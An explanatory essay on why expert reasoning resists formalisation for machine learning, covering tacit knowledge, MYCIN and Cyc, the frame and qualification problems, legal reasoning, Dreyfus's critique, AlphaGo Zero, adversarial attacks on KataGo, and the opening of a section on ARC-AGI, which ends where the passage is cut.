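# Why high-level human reasoning is hard to formalise for machine learning, and what follows for autonomous decisions

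## What it means to formalise reasoning for a machine that learns

To formalise a piece of reasoning is to state it precisely enough that a machine can carry it out or learn to. Artificial intelligence researchers have attempted this since the 1950s and have succeeded much more with some kinds of reasoning than with others. A doctor's decision about blood pressure medication shows where the difficulty starts. A guideline sets a target, and when a patient's readings are above it, the textbook step is to raise the dose. But this patient is 86, lives alone and has fallen twice since the last increase, so the doctor leaves the dose unchanged.

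To learn to decide like this doctor, a machine would need more than an exception for frail patients. Such an exception mostly replaces one difficulty with others, because frailty has no sharp boundary and some frail patients should get the higher dose anyway. The doctor would also have withheld the higher dose from a patient whose pressure rises only in the clinic, or from one who has quietly stopped taking the tablets, and she could keep adding cases for a long time without listing them all (logicians know a version of this as the qualification problem). If a student asks for her reason, she will give one, probably a good one, but it won't be a procedure the student could apply to the next hundred patients to reach the same decisions.

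Her decision is an example of high-level reasoning, which means planning, weighing evidence, choosing goals and judging quality, as opposed to perceiving something or carrying out a fixed procedure. A specification is anything that tells a machine what counts as doing such a task well. How much a poor specification matters depends on how far the machine acts alone. Autonomous decision-making means choosing and acting without a person approving each step, including choosing when to stop or ask. The doctor who left the dose alone also decided that she didn't need to phone a colleague, and a machine in her place would need a specification for that decision too.

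### Four routes to a specification

People have supplied specifications in four ways.

- Experts write rules and a program applies them. This demands experts who can say what they do, exceptions included.
- A learning system adjusts itself until its output resembles what people did in recorded cases. This demands records that contain whatever those people were reacting to.
- People or programs score outcomes, and the system tries things and shifts towards whatever scored higher. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. It demands that somebody can tell a good outcome from a bad one, cheaply and many thousands of times, though nobody has to know how to reach it.
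- People write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a person or another model grades each answer against it. This demands that they can say in advance what makes an answer good and how much each part of it counts.

Developers mix these freely. A typical language model of the 2020s learns first from human text and then from rewards, which come from both rubrics and programs that check answers.

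Each route fails to capture the blood pressure decision for a different reason. Rules would need endless exceptions. In the patient's record, a high reading and an unchanged dose would look exactly like an oversight. Scoring outcomes would mean waiting years for a stroke or a broken hip, and even then one patient's outcome wouldn't show what would have happened under the other choice. A rubric might include "takes frailty into account", but the grader would still have to judge what that requires.

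### What experts leave out

The missing part is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can use in practice but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth by which they recognised it.

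*The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) also sets out Polanyi's explanation of why we cannot tell all we know. A person attends *from* a mass of clues *to* the whole that they make up. Lowney gives the example of a portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells assembled from photographs of other women. A viewer who looks at the individual photographs loses sight of the portrait. Inspecting the clues changes how they work, and it relies on further clues that the viewer is not inspecting, so no list of the clues can be complete. Polanyi thought the same structure applied to everything from riding a bicycle to scientific discovery. If he was right, the doctor's judgement depends on tacit knowledge as much as her manual skill does.

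The economist David Autor applied this idea to machines in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He argued that a programmer can automate a task only when someone can supply the full procedure. Computers had therefore taken over routine work that follows codified instructions, such as clerical and repetitive production jobs. They had made little progress at the two ends of the labour market: manual jobs like cleaning, which call for adaptability and visual recognition, and professional and managerial work, including the doctor's, which calls for problem-solving, intuition and persuasion.

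Polanyi argued from philosophy and Autor from employment patterns, but researchers can also measure whether experts leave things out. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little direct access to the processes behind their own judgements and offer plausible theories instead of reporting what happened. The clearest counts of what experts omit come from surgical teaching. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same three using cognitive task analysis, a structured method in which an analyst presses an expert about each step and decision. The researchers used interviews with three more surgeons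 to build a reference list of 46 steps, and checked everything the experts had said against it.

| Kind of step | On the reference list | Left out while teaching, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained *how* to perform fewer than four of the 27 actions. In the interviews, they described 20 of the 46 steps when speaking freely and 31 after the analyst prompted them.

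The 73% is based on only three experts and five decision steps, so it should carry little weight as a number. Other work gives some support to the direction of the finding. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, a 2007 manuscript by Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, had applied the same approach to colonoscopy, with three surgeons, a checklist of 26 steps and a table of 16 decisions. One of the surgeons described only half of the "how-to" steps. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, reports, citing earlier work, that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of analytical and critical decisions.

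These studies measure the gap between what experts say and what they could say, but not the further gap Polanyi described, between what they could say and what they know. An expert who omits a step while teaching may still be able to state it, and prompting brought back eleven more steps on average. Recovering such knowledge is useful. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on such interviews produced a large gain in learning, with an effect size of 0.87 (roughly, that many standard deviations). But the reference list also came from interviews, so it leaves out anything that no surgeon could put into words.

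Lowney reports a related distinction that the sociologist Harry Collins drew between three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some knowledge is tacit only because expert and apprentice have never spelled it out. Bodily skill is tacit for the person who has it, though Collins thought science could in principle describe it. He thought collective knowledge, the shared social sense of what is appropriate when, was out of reach, at least so far. For example, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but everyone involved knows that this would not be a right move. Much of the doctor's decision relies on collective knowledge, because it depends on what her profession and this patient would regard as reasonable care.

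### The expectation that reasoning would be easy

A second paradox led people to expect nearly the reverse. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level fairly easily, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because evolution has refined them for what he estimated was a billion years. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it. On this view, reasoning should be the easy part for a machine. Early results seemed to support this, since programs had done algebra, geometry and board games decades before they could tell a cup from a chair.

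The two paradoxes give contradictory answers about the doctor. Autor's argument implies that her work resists automation because nobody can supply the procedure, while Moravec's implies that it should be automated early because it is abstract thought. They conflict because "reasoning" can refer to different kinds of problem. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which worked out problems such as how to stack blocks. Those problems are set in a closed world, where the programmer has stated every object, every permitted move and the goal. The doctor works in an open world, where reasoning draws on common sense. Narayanan notes that people who invoke the paradox themselves count common sense among the things that are easy for humans and hard for machines.

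Narayanan's more basic complaint is that nobody ever tested the paradox. A test would require sampling tasks of all kinds and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers don't discuss the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring an image's brightness, because they are dull, and they mostly leave alone the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Excluding both groups produces a strong inverse relation among the remaining tasks, even if there is none across all tasks. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes a weaker claim that survives this objection, which is that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline each cat in a photograph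 until the 2010s. This is enough to show that human effort is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, but it doesn't justify a forecast in either direction. Vision was once a standard example of what machines couldn't do, but they improved at it quickly after about 2012.

Narayanan suggests, with a "maybe", that the limit comes from feedback rather than evolution. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each, but no system can write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately and accurately which were good. On this view, the difficulty depends on the kind of specification available, not the kind of thinking involved. A checkable task has a result that a program can mark right or wrong, whereas a judgement task has a result that only informed people can assess, often late and with disagreement. The blood pressure decision is a judgement task, as are most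 of the things people mean when they speak of good judgement. Rubrics are an attempt to create for these tasks the kind of feedback that chess provides automatically.

### Throwing away what people can say

The success of learning from examples raised the opposite worry, that machines were being made to learn even what people know explicitly and could simply state. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher, called this "Polanyi's revenge" in a column for Communications of the ACM that he wrote after Geoffrey Hinton's 2019 Turing Award lecture. Hinton had contrasted learning with giving computers task-specific knowledge, and clearly favoured learning. Kambhampati agreed that this was right for faces and voices, where people have no theory to give the machine, but objected that the field had begun to learn everything from data. Researchers had trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions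 of examples, although the puzzle's rules are short. He had heard of companies turning their standard operating procedures into training data so that a system could relearn them. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the manual and insists on learning by watching.

He feared more than inefficiency. The ink marks that surgeons draw on skin next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. Any dermatologist could have explained in one sentence that ink is not a symptom, but the system had no way to use that explanation.

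The claim that learning systems cannot take advice no longer holds in general, because a person can now paste an operating procedure into a language model as ordinary text, and the model will usually act on it. Choosing between rules and examples still involves a trade-off. Rules leave out what experts cannot put into words, while examples can leave out something an expert could have stated immediately. That omission may go unnoticed until a case has the ink without the tumour, or the tumour without the ink.

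### Copying a method and matching a result

Even if nobody can fully write down how people reason, a machine may reach the same results by a different method. People often conflate the limits of describing human reasoning with the limits of what a machine can achieve. Polanyi's argument and the surgical studies are evidence of the former, but they provide very little evidence of the latter. The writer Nicholas Carr made the practical point in 2014 that the purpose of automating a task is to reproduce the outcome, and the means can differ.

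Driving shows how the inference fails. Lowney recounts that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never drive, because driving depends on skills that nobody can spell out as the explicit instructions a computer needs. Collins also ruled out computers driving through traffic to a destination, arguing that this takes social knowledge. Cars can now drive themselves through traffic to a destination. Dreyfus may have been right that no one can write the skill down, but he was wrong to assume that a computer needs written instructions, which was true of the programs of his day but is not true of a system that learns.

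Whether the first claim survives such successes is still disputed. Collins argues that once a machine performs a task, the knowledge has become explicit, since engineers can take the machine apart and state how the pieces work together. Lowney disagrees. In a neural network, the layers between input and output hold intermediate results whose roles the programmers cannot directly identify, and they have to keep amending any rule they write to summarise the network's behaviour as exceptions appear. On his view, the network has acquired something like tacit knowledge of its own, which nobody has explained. Lowney's view better describes how far engineers actually understand large networks, though Collins could fairly answer that he meant explicable in principle.

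The second claim is the one that bears on what machines can do, and the eight cases below test it, from a medical program of the 1970s to AI systems that do AI research. To judge whether a machine has matched a human result, somebody has to be able to recognise that result. This is simple for a proof or a collision, but people may disagree about whether a doctor was right to leave a dose unchanged. A system that agrees with the doctor on a thousand ordinary patients, but uses a different method, may still disagree about the patient who is 86 and keeps falling. Two methods are most likely to give different answers in unusual cases, which are also where a machine acting alone would most need to notice that its rule had stopped applying.

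## MYCIN and Cyc, where reasoning was written down as rules

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s by questioning specialists in infectious disease and turning their answers into rules. The task requires judgement because treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the physician has to cover the likely organisms without giving unnecessary drugs.

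### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes MYCIN's original 200 rules. By 1978 there were almost 500. Each rule has a premise, a conclusion and a number for how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

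The program applied these rules by backward chaining, starting from the goal and working back to the facts. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about organisms and checked their premises. Any premise it couldn't yet settle became a new goal, with its own rules to try. If no rule could settle a premise, the program prompted the physician for the information.

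*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a MYCIN consultation about a patient with bacterial meningitis. One rule counts corticosteroid treatment as evidence for *E. coli*, so the program had to establish whether the patient was taking steroids. Under a second rule, a patient who isn't immunosuppressed has not received them. Under a third, a patient who isn't a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) isn't immunosuppressed. The program therefore prompted the physician to say whether the patient was a compromised host. When the physician typed "no", the program applied the third rule, then the second, and dropped the *E. coli* rule. At any point the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind a question.

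The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). A premise is only as certain as its weakest condition. If the three conditions in the rule about Enterobacteriaceae have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the premise gets 0.6 and the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When two rules support the same conclusion, their certainty factors combine as

CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1).

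With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half the remaining distance to certainty, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the total, and the total never exceeds 1.

Support for a hypothesis accumulated quickly in MYCIN, where ten rules of 0.3 each reached 0.97, even if several of them rested on much the same observation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, describes a worse problem with contrary evidence. The program at first subtracted the total against a hypothesis from the total for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could add up to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut this to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold for treating a hypothesis as supported. The builders changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave 0.99. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and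 Shortliffe later favoured a replacement based on probability theory.

The meaning of the certainty factors is more of a problem than how they were combined. Several organisms may be responsible for an infection in a patient with burns, but the experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Its certainty factor therefore mixes how likely the organism is with how bad it would be to miss it. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, it might also include the rule writer's doubts about the rule. The program included the experts' judgement of what matters, but nobody could separate out that judgement and examine it afterwards.

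### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

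| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases (of 10) where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
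| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which supports the claim that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. There was also little agreement among the judges. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four would have added a second drug, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

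The comparison was fair to the human prescribers, who had the same summaries as MYCIN, but it tested only how well each chose drugs based on the findings. Somebody had already examined each patient and decided what was worth writing down.

MYCIN never went into routine use. It faced several obstacles unrelated to the quality of its prescriptions. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting, and three years later Yu and colleagues still listed physician acceptance, effects on patients, cost and legal status as open questions. It was also slow to consult, since a physician had to type in the case by answering questions one at a time. In one consultation that Clancey prints, question 39 was still about risk factors.

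### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, expected that its rules could also be used for teaching. He built GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students in the rules, but found that it could not justify them or fully explain the approach to diagnosis.

One MYCIN rule barred tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact. Clancey reports that when the team asked physicians to explain the reasons for rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took.

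The strategy was harder to find, because it lay in the order of the conditions. A rule linking alcoholism to certain bacteria has five of them:

1. the infection is meningitis
2. there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism
3. the meningitis is bacterial
4. the patient is over 17
5. the patient is an alcoholic

MYCIN worked through the rule's conditions in the order they were written, although in logic the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. It settled whether there was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. The order was an unlabelled plan for working from the general to the specific. The age condition stopped the program from asking whether a child drank alcohol. Nothing in the rule distinguished the plan or the age condition from medical evidence.

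Elsewhere the order had no meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who watched it ask about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then alcohol might have looked in vain for a line of thought connecting the questions.

The evaluation showed that a program can prescribe well without knowing the reasons behind its rules. Those reasons matter when a rule should be broken. A physician who knows why the tetracycline rule exists also knows that stained teeth are better than a fatal infection, and can break the rule on purpose. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where the fungus lives. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can see that freak winds might have carried the fungus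 to them, as they had, whereas a rule that ties the disease to travel would count against the correct diagnosis. MYCIN could not recognise such a case, so it needed a physician to do so.

Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which separated the medical facts from the method of using them. It had an explicit hierarchy of diseases, labelled relations such as "cause" and "subtype", and a general strategy written as rules that mentioned no particular disease. One of these rules, which came after the rule for common causes, was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". NEOMYCIN also asked whether a patient was a compromised host before asking about a specific blood count, much as a physician starts with the broader question.

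Recovering all this took many hours with the original rule authors, and the reasons behind the rules had no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding, and how far to go depends on who is asking. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls first writing an essay in 1975 on why this one rule was so hard to understand. In the 1970s the team thought of such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey regarded them as rationales that people construct afterwards, which help in interpreting and improving a rule but don't prove that it is right.

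### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

MYCIN often lacked everyday facts rather than medical ones, such as that people dislike black teeth or that wind carries dust. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a machine this kind of knowledge. He planned to identify what people ordinarily know about the world, other people and popular culture, and to have a large team type it in as formal statements from which a program could infer others.

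Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, uses one of Lenat's examples to show what this involved. The instruction "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" assumes, among other things, that the person is about to go out, isn't a baby and can afford an umbrella. Lenat accepted that such a list has no end and thought it pointless to write one out for each sentence. He proposed instead to describe a situation by its position on about twelve dimensions, such as the time, the culture and who would know the relevant facts. The program could then retrieve an assumption only when it was needed to answer a question. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of endless lists, but it works only if the assumptions are already stored.

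Franklin credits Cyc with progress on context, but notes that the coding remained unfinished after "person-centuries" of effort and that nobody had got the scheme for context to work. The knowledge base grew to tens of millions of statements. It found uses on bounded subjects, and in 2010 Lenat and colleagues described using it to answer clinical researchers' queries. Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023, largely because a person can inspect every step of an inference made from written facts. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed endless facts and couldn't gather them itself. Lenat's point about inspection is a good one, but it doesn't answer Domingos's objection.

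In 2012 Franklin thought it was an open question whether any AI system would match an ordinary reasonable person's stock of common sense, and was sure that none would soon. The second judgement now looks wrong, because language models can handle most questions like the one about the umbrella. They learned to do so from text, without a team entering the assumptions.

### Exceptions without end, and things that stay the same

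The umbrella instruction runs into the qualification problem, as the blood pressure guideline did. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated the problem in 1980 with a rowboat. Suppose a program has the rule that a person with a boat can row across the river. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, the hull is sound, the river isn't frozen and the boat isn't chained to a post. Anyone can keep adding conditions, so a program that had to prove them all before setting out would never start.

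McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, which, like related "default" logics, replaces the list with one condition: a person with a boat can cross *unless something is abnormal*. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal until its facts imply otherwise. If it is given only the fact that there is a boat, it concludes that the crossing will succeed. If it is then told that an oar is broken and that broken oars are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. Standard logic can't do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

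Default logic removes the need to prove every condition, but someone still has to supply the exceptions. A program told that a beaver has chewed the left oar will still conclude that the boat can cross the river unless someone has written a rule that chewing can break an oar. Default logics also need a way to choose between two conflicting defaults when neither is more specific.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of stating everything that an action doesn't change. Suppose a red box is on a table and a cup is on a shelf, and a program has the rule that moving a thing to a place puts it in that place. If a robot moves the box to the floor, the program can prove that the box is on the floor. It can't prove that the box is still red or that the cup is still on the shelf, because it has no rule that those facts remain true after the move.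 The programmer can add "moving a thing doesn't change its colour". But with 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, the programmer may need up to 1,000 such statements, because each action leaves most properties unchanged.

In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed a flaw in the obvious shortcut of assuming that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The logics of the time allowed the expected story, in which the victim dies, but also one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each story contains one departure from the assumption, so the assumption gave no reason to prefer the first.

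Raymond Reiter published a tidier solution in 1991. It uses one statement for each property, listing everything that can change that property. A thing is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was red before and the action didn't paint it another colour. Fifty statements can then replace a thousand. This largely solves the problem in a closed world, where a programmer can list every cause of change. It doesn't account for how a person who hears that a bridge has closed realises that dinner will be late, because nobody has a complete list of what can delay dinner.

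### The same obstacles in law

Franklin concludes that fifty years of work had failed to fully automate legal decisions, although software had become good at organising evidence and showing how arguments fit together. Law might seem a better prospect than common sense, because lawyers already work with written rules and give their reasons in writing, but the difficulties arose mostly where a legal question involved everyday life.

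He takes up the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. Does it cover motorcycles, or roller skates? Fuzzy logic, which lets a thing belong to a category to some degree, might score a car at 1, a motorcycle at 0.5 and roller skates at 0.1. A person deciding the case would more likely ask what the ban is for than how well each item fits the category. If the ban is meant to protect people from injury, roller skates hardly matter. The tetracycline rule has the same gap, because it doesn't state the purpose that determines when it applies.

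Precedent raises a further difficulty. In *Popov v. Hayashi*, two baseball fans disputed a valuable home-run ball that one had partly caught before a mob knocked him down and the other had then picked up. The court looked at old hunting cases. In one, a hunter who had chased a fox with hounds had no claim against someone else who killed it, and in another, a whale that washed ashore belonged to the man who had harpooned it. Although a baseball is very different from a fox or a whale, the cases all involve incomplete possession, and to use the earlier ones a program needs to know that the courts decided as they did *because of* that feature. Franklin asks whether people who understand the cases must code this information or whether a system could find it itself, and he thinks the ambitions of the whole field depend on the answer.

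Even if a system represents every fact of a case, a judge may face a precedent on one side and a strong reason on the other. Franklin shows that a judge could write a respectable opinion either way, and cites the maxim that arguments "are to be weighed, not counted". MYCIN weighed its evidence, because specialists could supply the weights and the team could test the results on several hundred patients. A court balancing a person's rights against the state's interests has no comparable set of cases with agreed answers, so it is unclear how anyone would check the weights.

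### Dreyfus's critique, tested

Dreyfus, the philosopher who thought computers would never drive, had predicted much of this. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *Mind over Machine* (1986, with his brother Stuart), he argued that experts mostly size up a situation and respond rather than follow rules, and that people stop using the rules they learned as beginners as their skill grows. Sizing up a situation depends on a background sense of what matters, which people have because they have bodies, needs and a culture. Dreyfus thought this background was not a collection of facts, and that typing in more facts would therefore never produce it.

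Dreyfus has a good record as a critic of systems of written rules. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover an important new theorem. Dreyfus said such forecasts would fail, and they did. The physicians who couldn't justify their own rules behaved as he would have expected, and Cyc's unfinished store of facts is close to a direct test of his claim about the background.

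MYCIN fits Dreyfus's account less well, because it prescribed about as well as specialists even though its rules left out much of how they think. Chess is also a poor fit. Dreyfus had mocked the early chess programs and then lost a game to one. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through search and an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned, without anything like a grandmaster's feel for a position. Dreyfus replied that chess is a domain isolated from the rest of life. That is a fair point, but it limits his thesis to open-ended tasks.

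Systems that learned from data later seriously undermined Dreyfus's wider claim that a machine without a human body and upbringing could not acquire the background. Self-driving cars are one counterexample, and language is another. In the 1950s the sentence "The box is in the pen" discouraged researchers in automatic translation, because a reader has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing instruments, so "pen" must mean an enclosure. Franklin still found translation software weak on context in 2012. Language models, which have no body and learned from text, now routinely get such sentences right. By 1992 Dreyfus had conceded that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies he cared about. In 2007 he said he had won because his opponents had given up, and he was right about the attempt to write the rules by hand.

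Alan Turing warned in 1950 that failing to find laws of behaviour doesn't show that there are none. A trained network follows exact laws when it picks the right meaning of "pen", because it works by arithmetic on stored numbers, but engineers can't easily work out a reason for the choice from those numbers.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to let such a system decide alone. A physician who doubted MYCIN could type WHY and see the rule it had used, though not the reason for the rule. A language model will give a reason for almost anything, but like Clancey's physicians, it may not be describing how it reached its answer. To find out whether it would break the tetracycline rule when a child's case justified it, somebody has to think of such cases and test the model on them.

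## Go and ARC-AGI, games with and without stated rules

The builders of MYCIN questioned specialists for years and still ended up with rules that nobody could fully justify. Programmers who work on the board game Go do not need to ask experts what counts as doing well, because the rules of the game already specify it. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture the opponent's groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

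A program can store everything relevant about a game of Go in progress: where the stones are, whose turn it is, and the recent moves, which matter because the rules forbid repeating a position. It can list every legal move and work out exactly which position each one leads to, so it can try a line of play without a real opponent. It can also score the final position, which required only a small change to the human rules. Under those rules, the result isn't well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories, so DeepMind researchers trained their program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a variant that gives a result for any final position.

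The rules of Go don't specify how to play well. Strong players talk about "influence" and "shape", but nobody has turned those words into a full procedure. Programs that relied on hand-written knowledge of the game reached only a strong amateur level.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. It relies on a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. The network starts with random weights, so at first neither output is useful.

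Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every position along a simulated line, it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

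Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.1, so its total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 61, or about 0.18. Move B has the same average value but a probability of 0.1 and only 4 visits, so its total is 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.3. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

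When a simulation reached a position the search had not yet examined, the network estimated its value, and the program averaged that estimate into Q for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chose a move, favouring those with the most visits. Moves chosen this way were usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.

The program then learned from the finished game. It adjusted the network to reduce

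(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. Here z is the actual result, +1 or −1, and v is the value that the network had predicted. The first term shrinks as predictions approach results. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, approach the search's visit proportions, π. The network thus learned to guess at once what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search started from better guesses. A new version of the network took over the job of generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

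After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, on a scale where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. Most of its strength therefore depended on looking ahead, which requires a simulator that is never wrong.

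Even the decision to stop playing followed an exact rule. AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, and the researchers wanted fewer than 5% of resignations to come in games it could still have won. To measure this, they made the program play one game in ten to the end without resigning. A doctor who stops a treatment cannot check in this way what would have happened if the treatment had continued.

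### Predicting expert moves and winning games

Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on records of human games to find out what human examples contribute. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger, and overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

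An expert's move is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for a good move. Training a network to match experts rewards it for reproducing their mistakes and penalises it for choosing better moves that they wouldn't play. The result doesn't show that human examples are useless, however. The records came from amateur games, and games between stronger players might have produced a stronger network. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved through self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online before it lost to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

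Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also learned much of what human players know, but in a different way. It learned standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was late to learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures that are among the first things human beginners are taught. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to formalise how people reason about Go, because the strongest player was developed without trying to do so.

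### A gap in superhuman play

A player that learns in a different order may also have gaps in unexpected places. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a search for such gaps, in which researchers trained a program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far above human level and also learned largely by self-play. The adversary plays unusual moves that lead to a position where a group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and the adversary captures it. This worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, who knew Go well, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

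KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which ran about 4,000 simulations per move. The developers then added positions from the newer attacks, but another retrained adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which ran about 65,000 simulations per move. The original attack had won more often, so the repairs made KataGo harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside, all easy for a person to handle.

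People who understand capture apply the idea to a group of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that works on the shapes common in its own games but fails on rings. The reward was correct, since KataGo lost the game when it lost the ring, and the score recorded a loss. Self-play probably produced too few positions with rings for the network to learn from. Adding examples of each new attack is like adding exceptions to the blood pressure guideline, and has the same problem. So even a complete specification doesn't guarantee that a system has learned the concept a person would use.

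### Puzzles that withhold the rule

Go programs receive the rules at the start. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule that nobody has stated. Each puzzle has a different rule, illustrated by a few pairs of small coloured grids. Each pair consists of an input and its output, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input.

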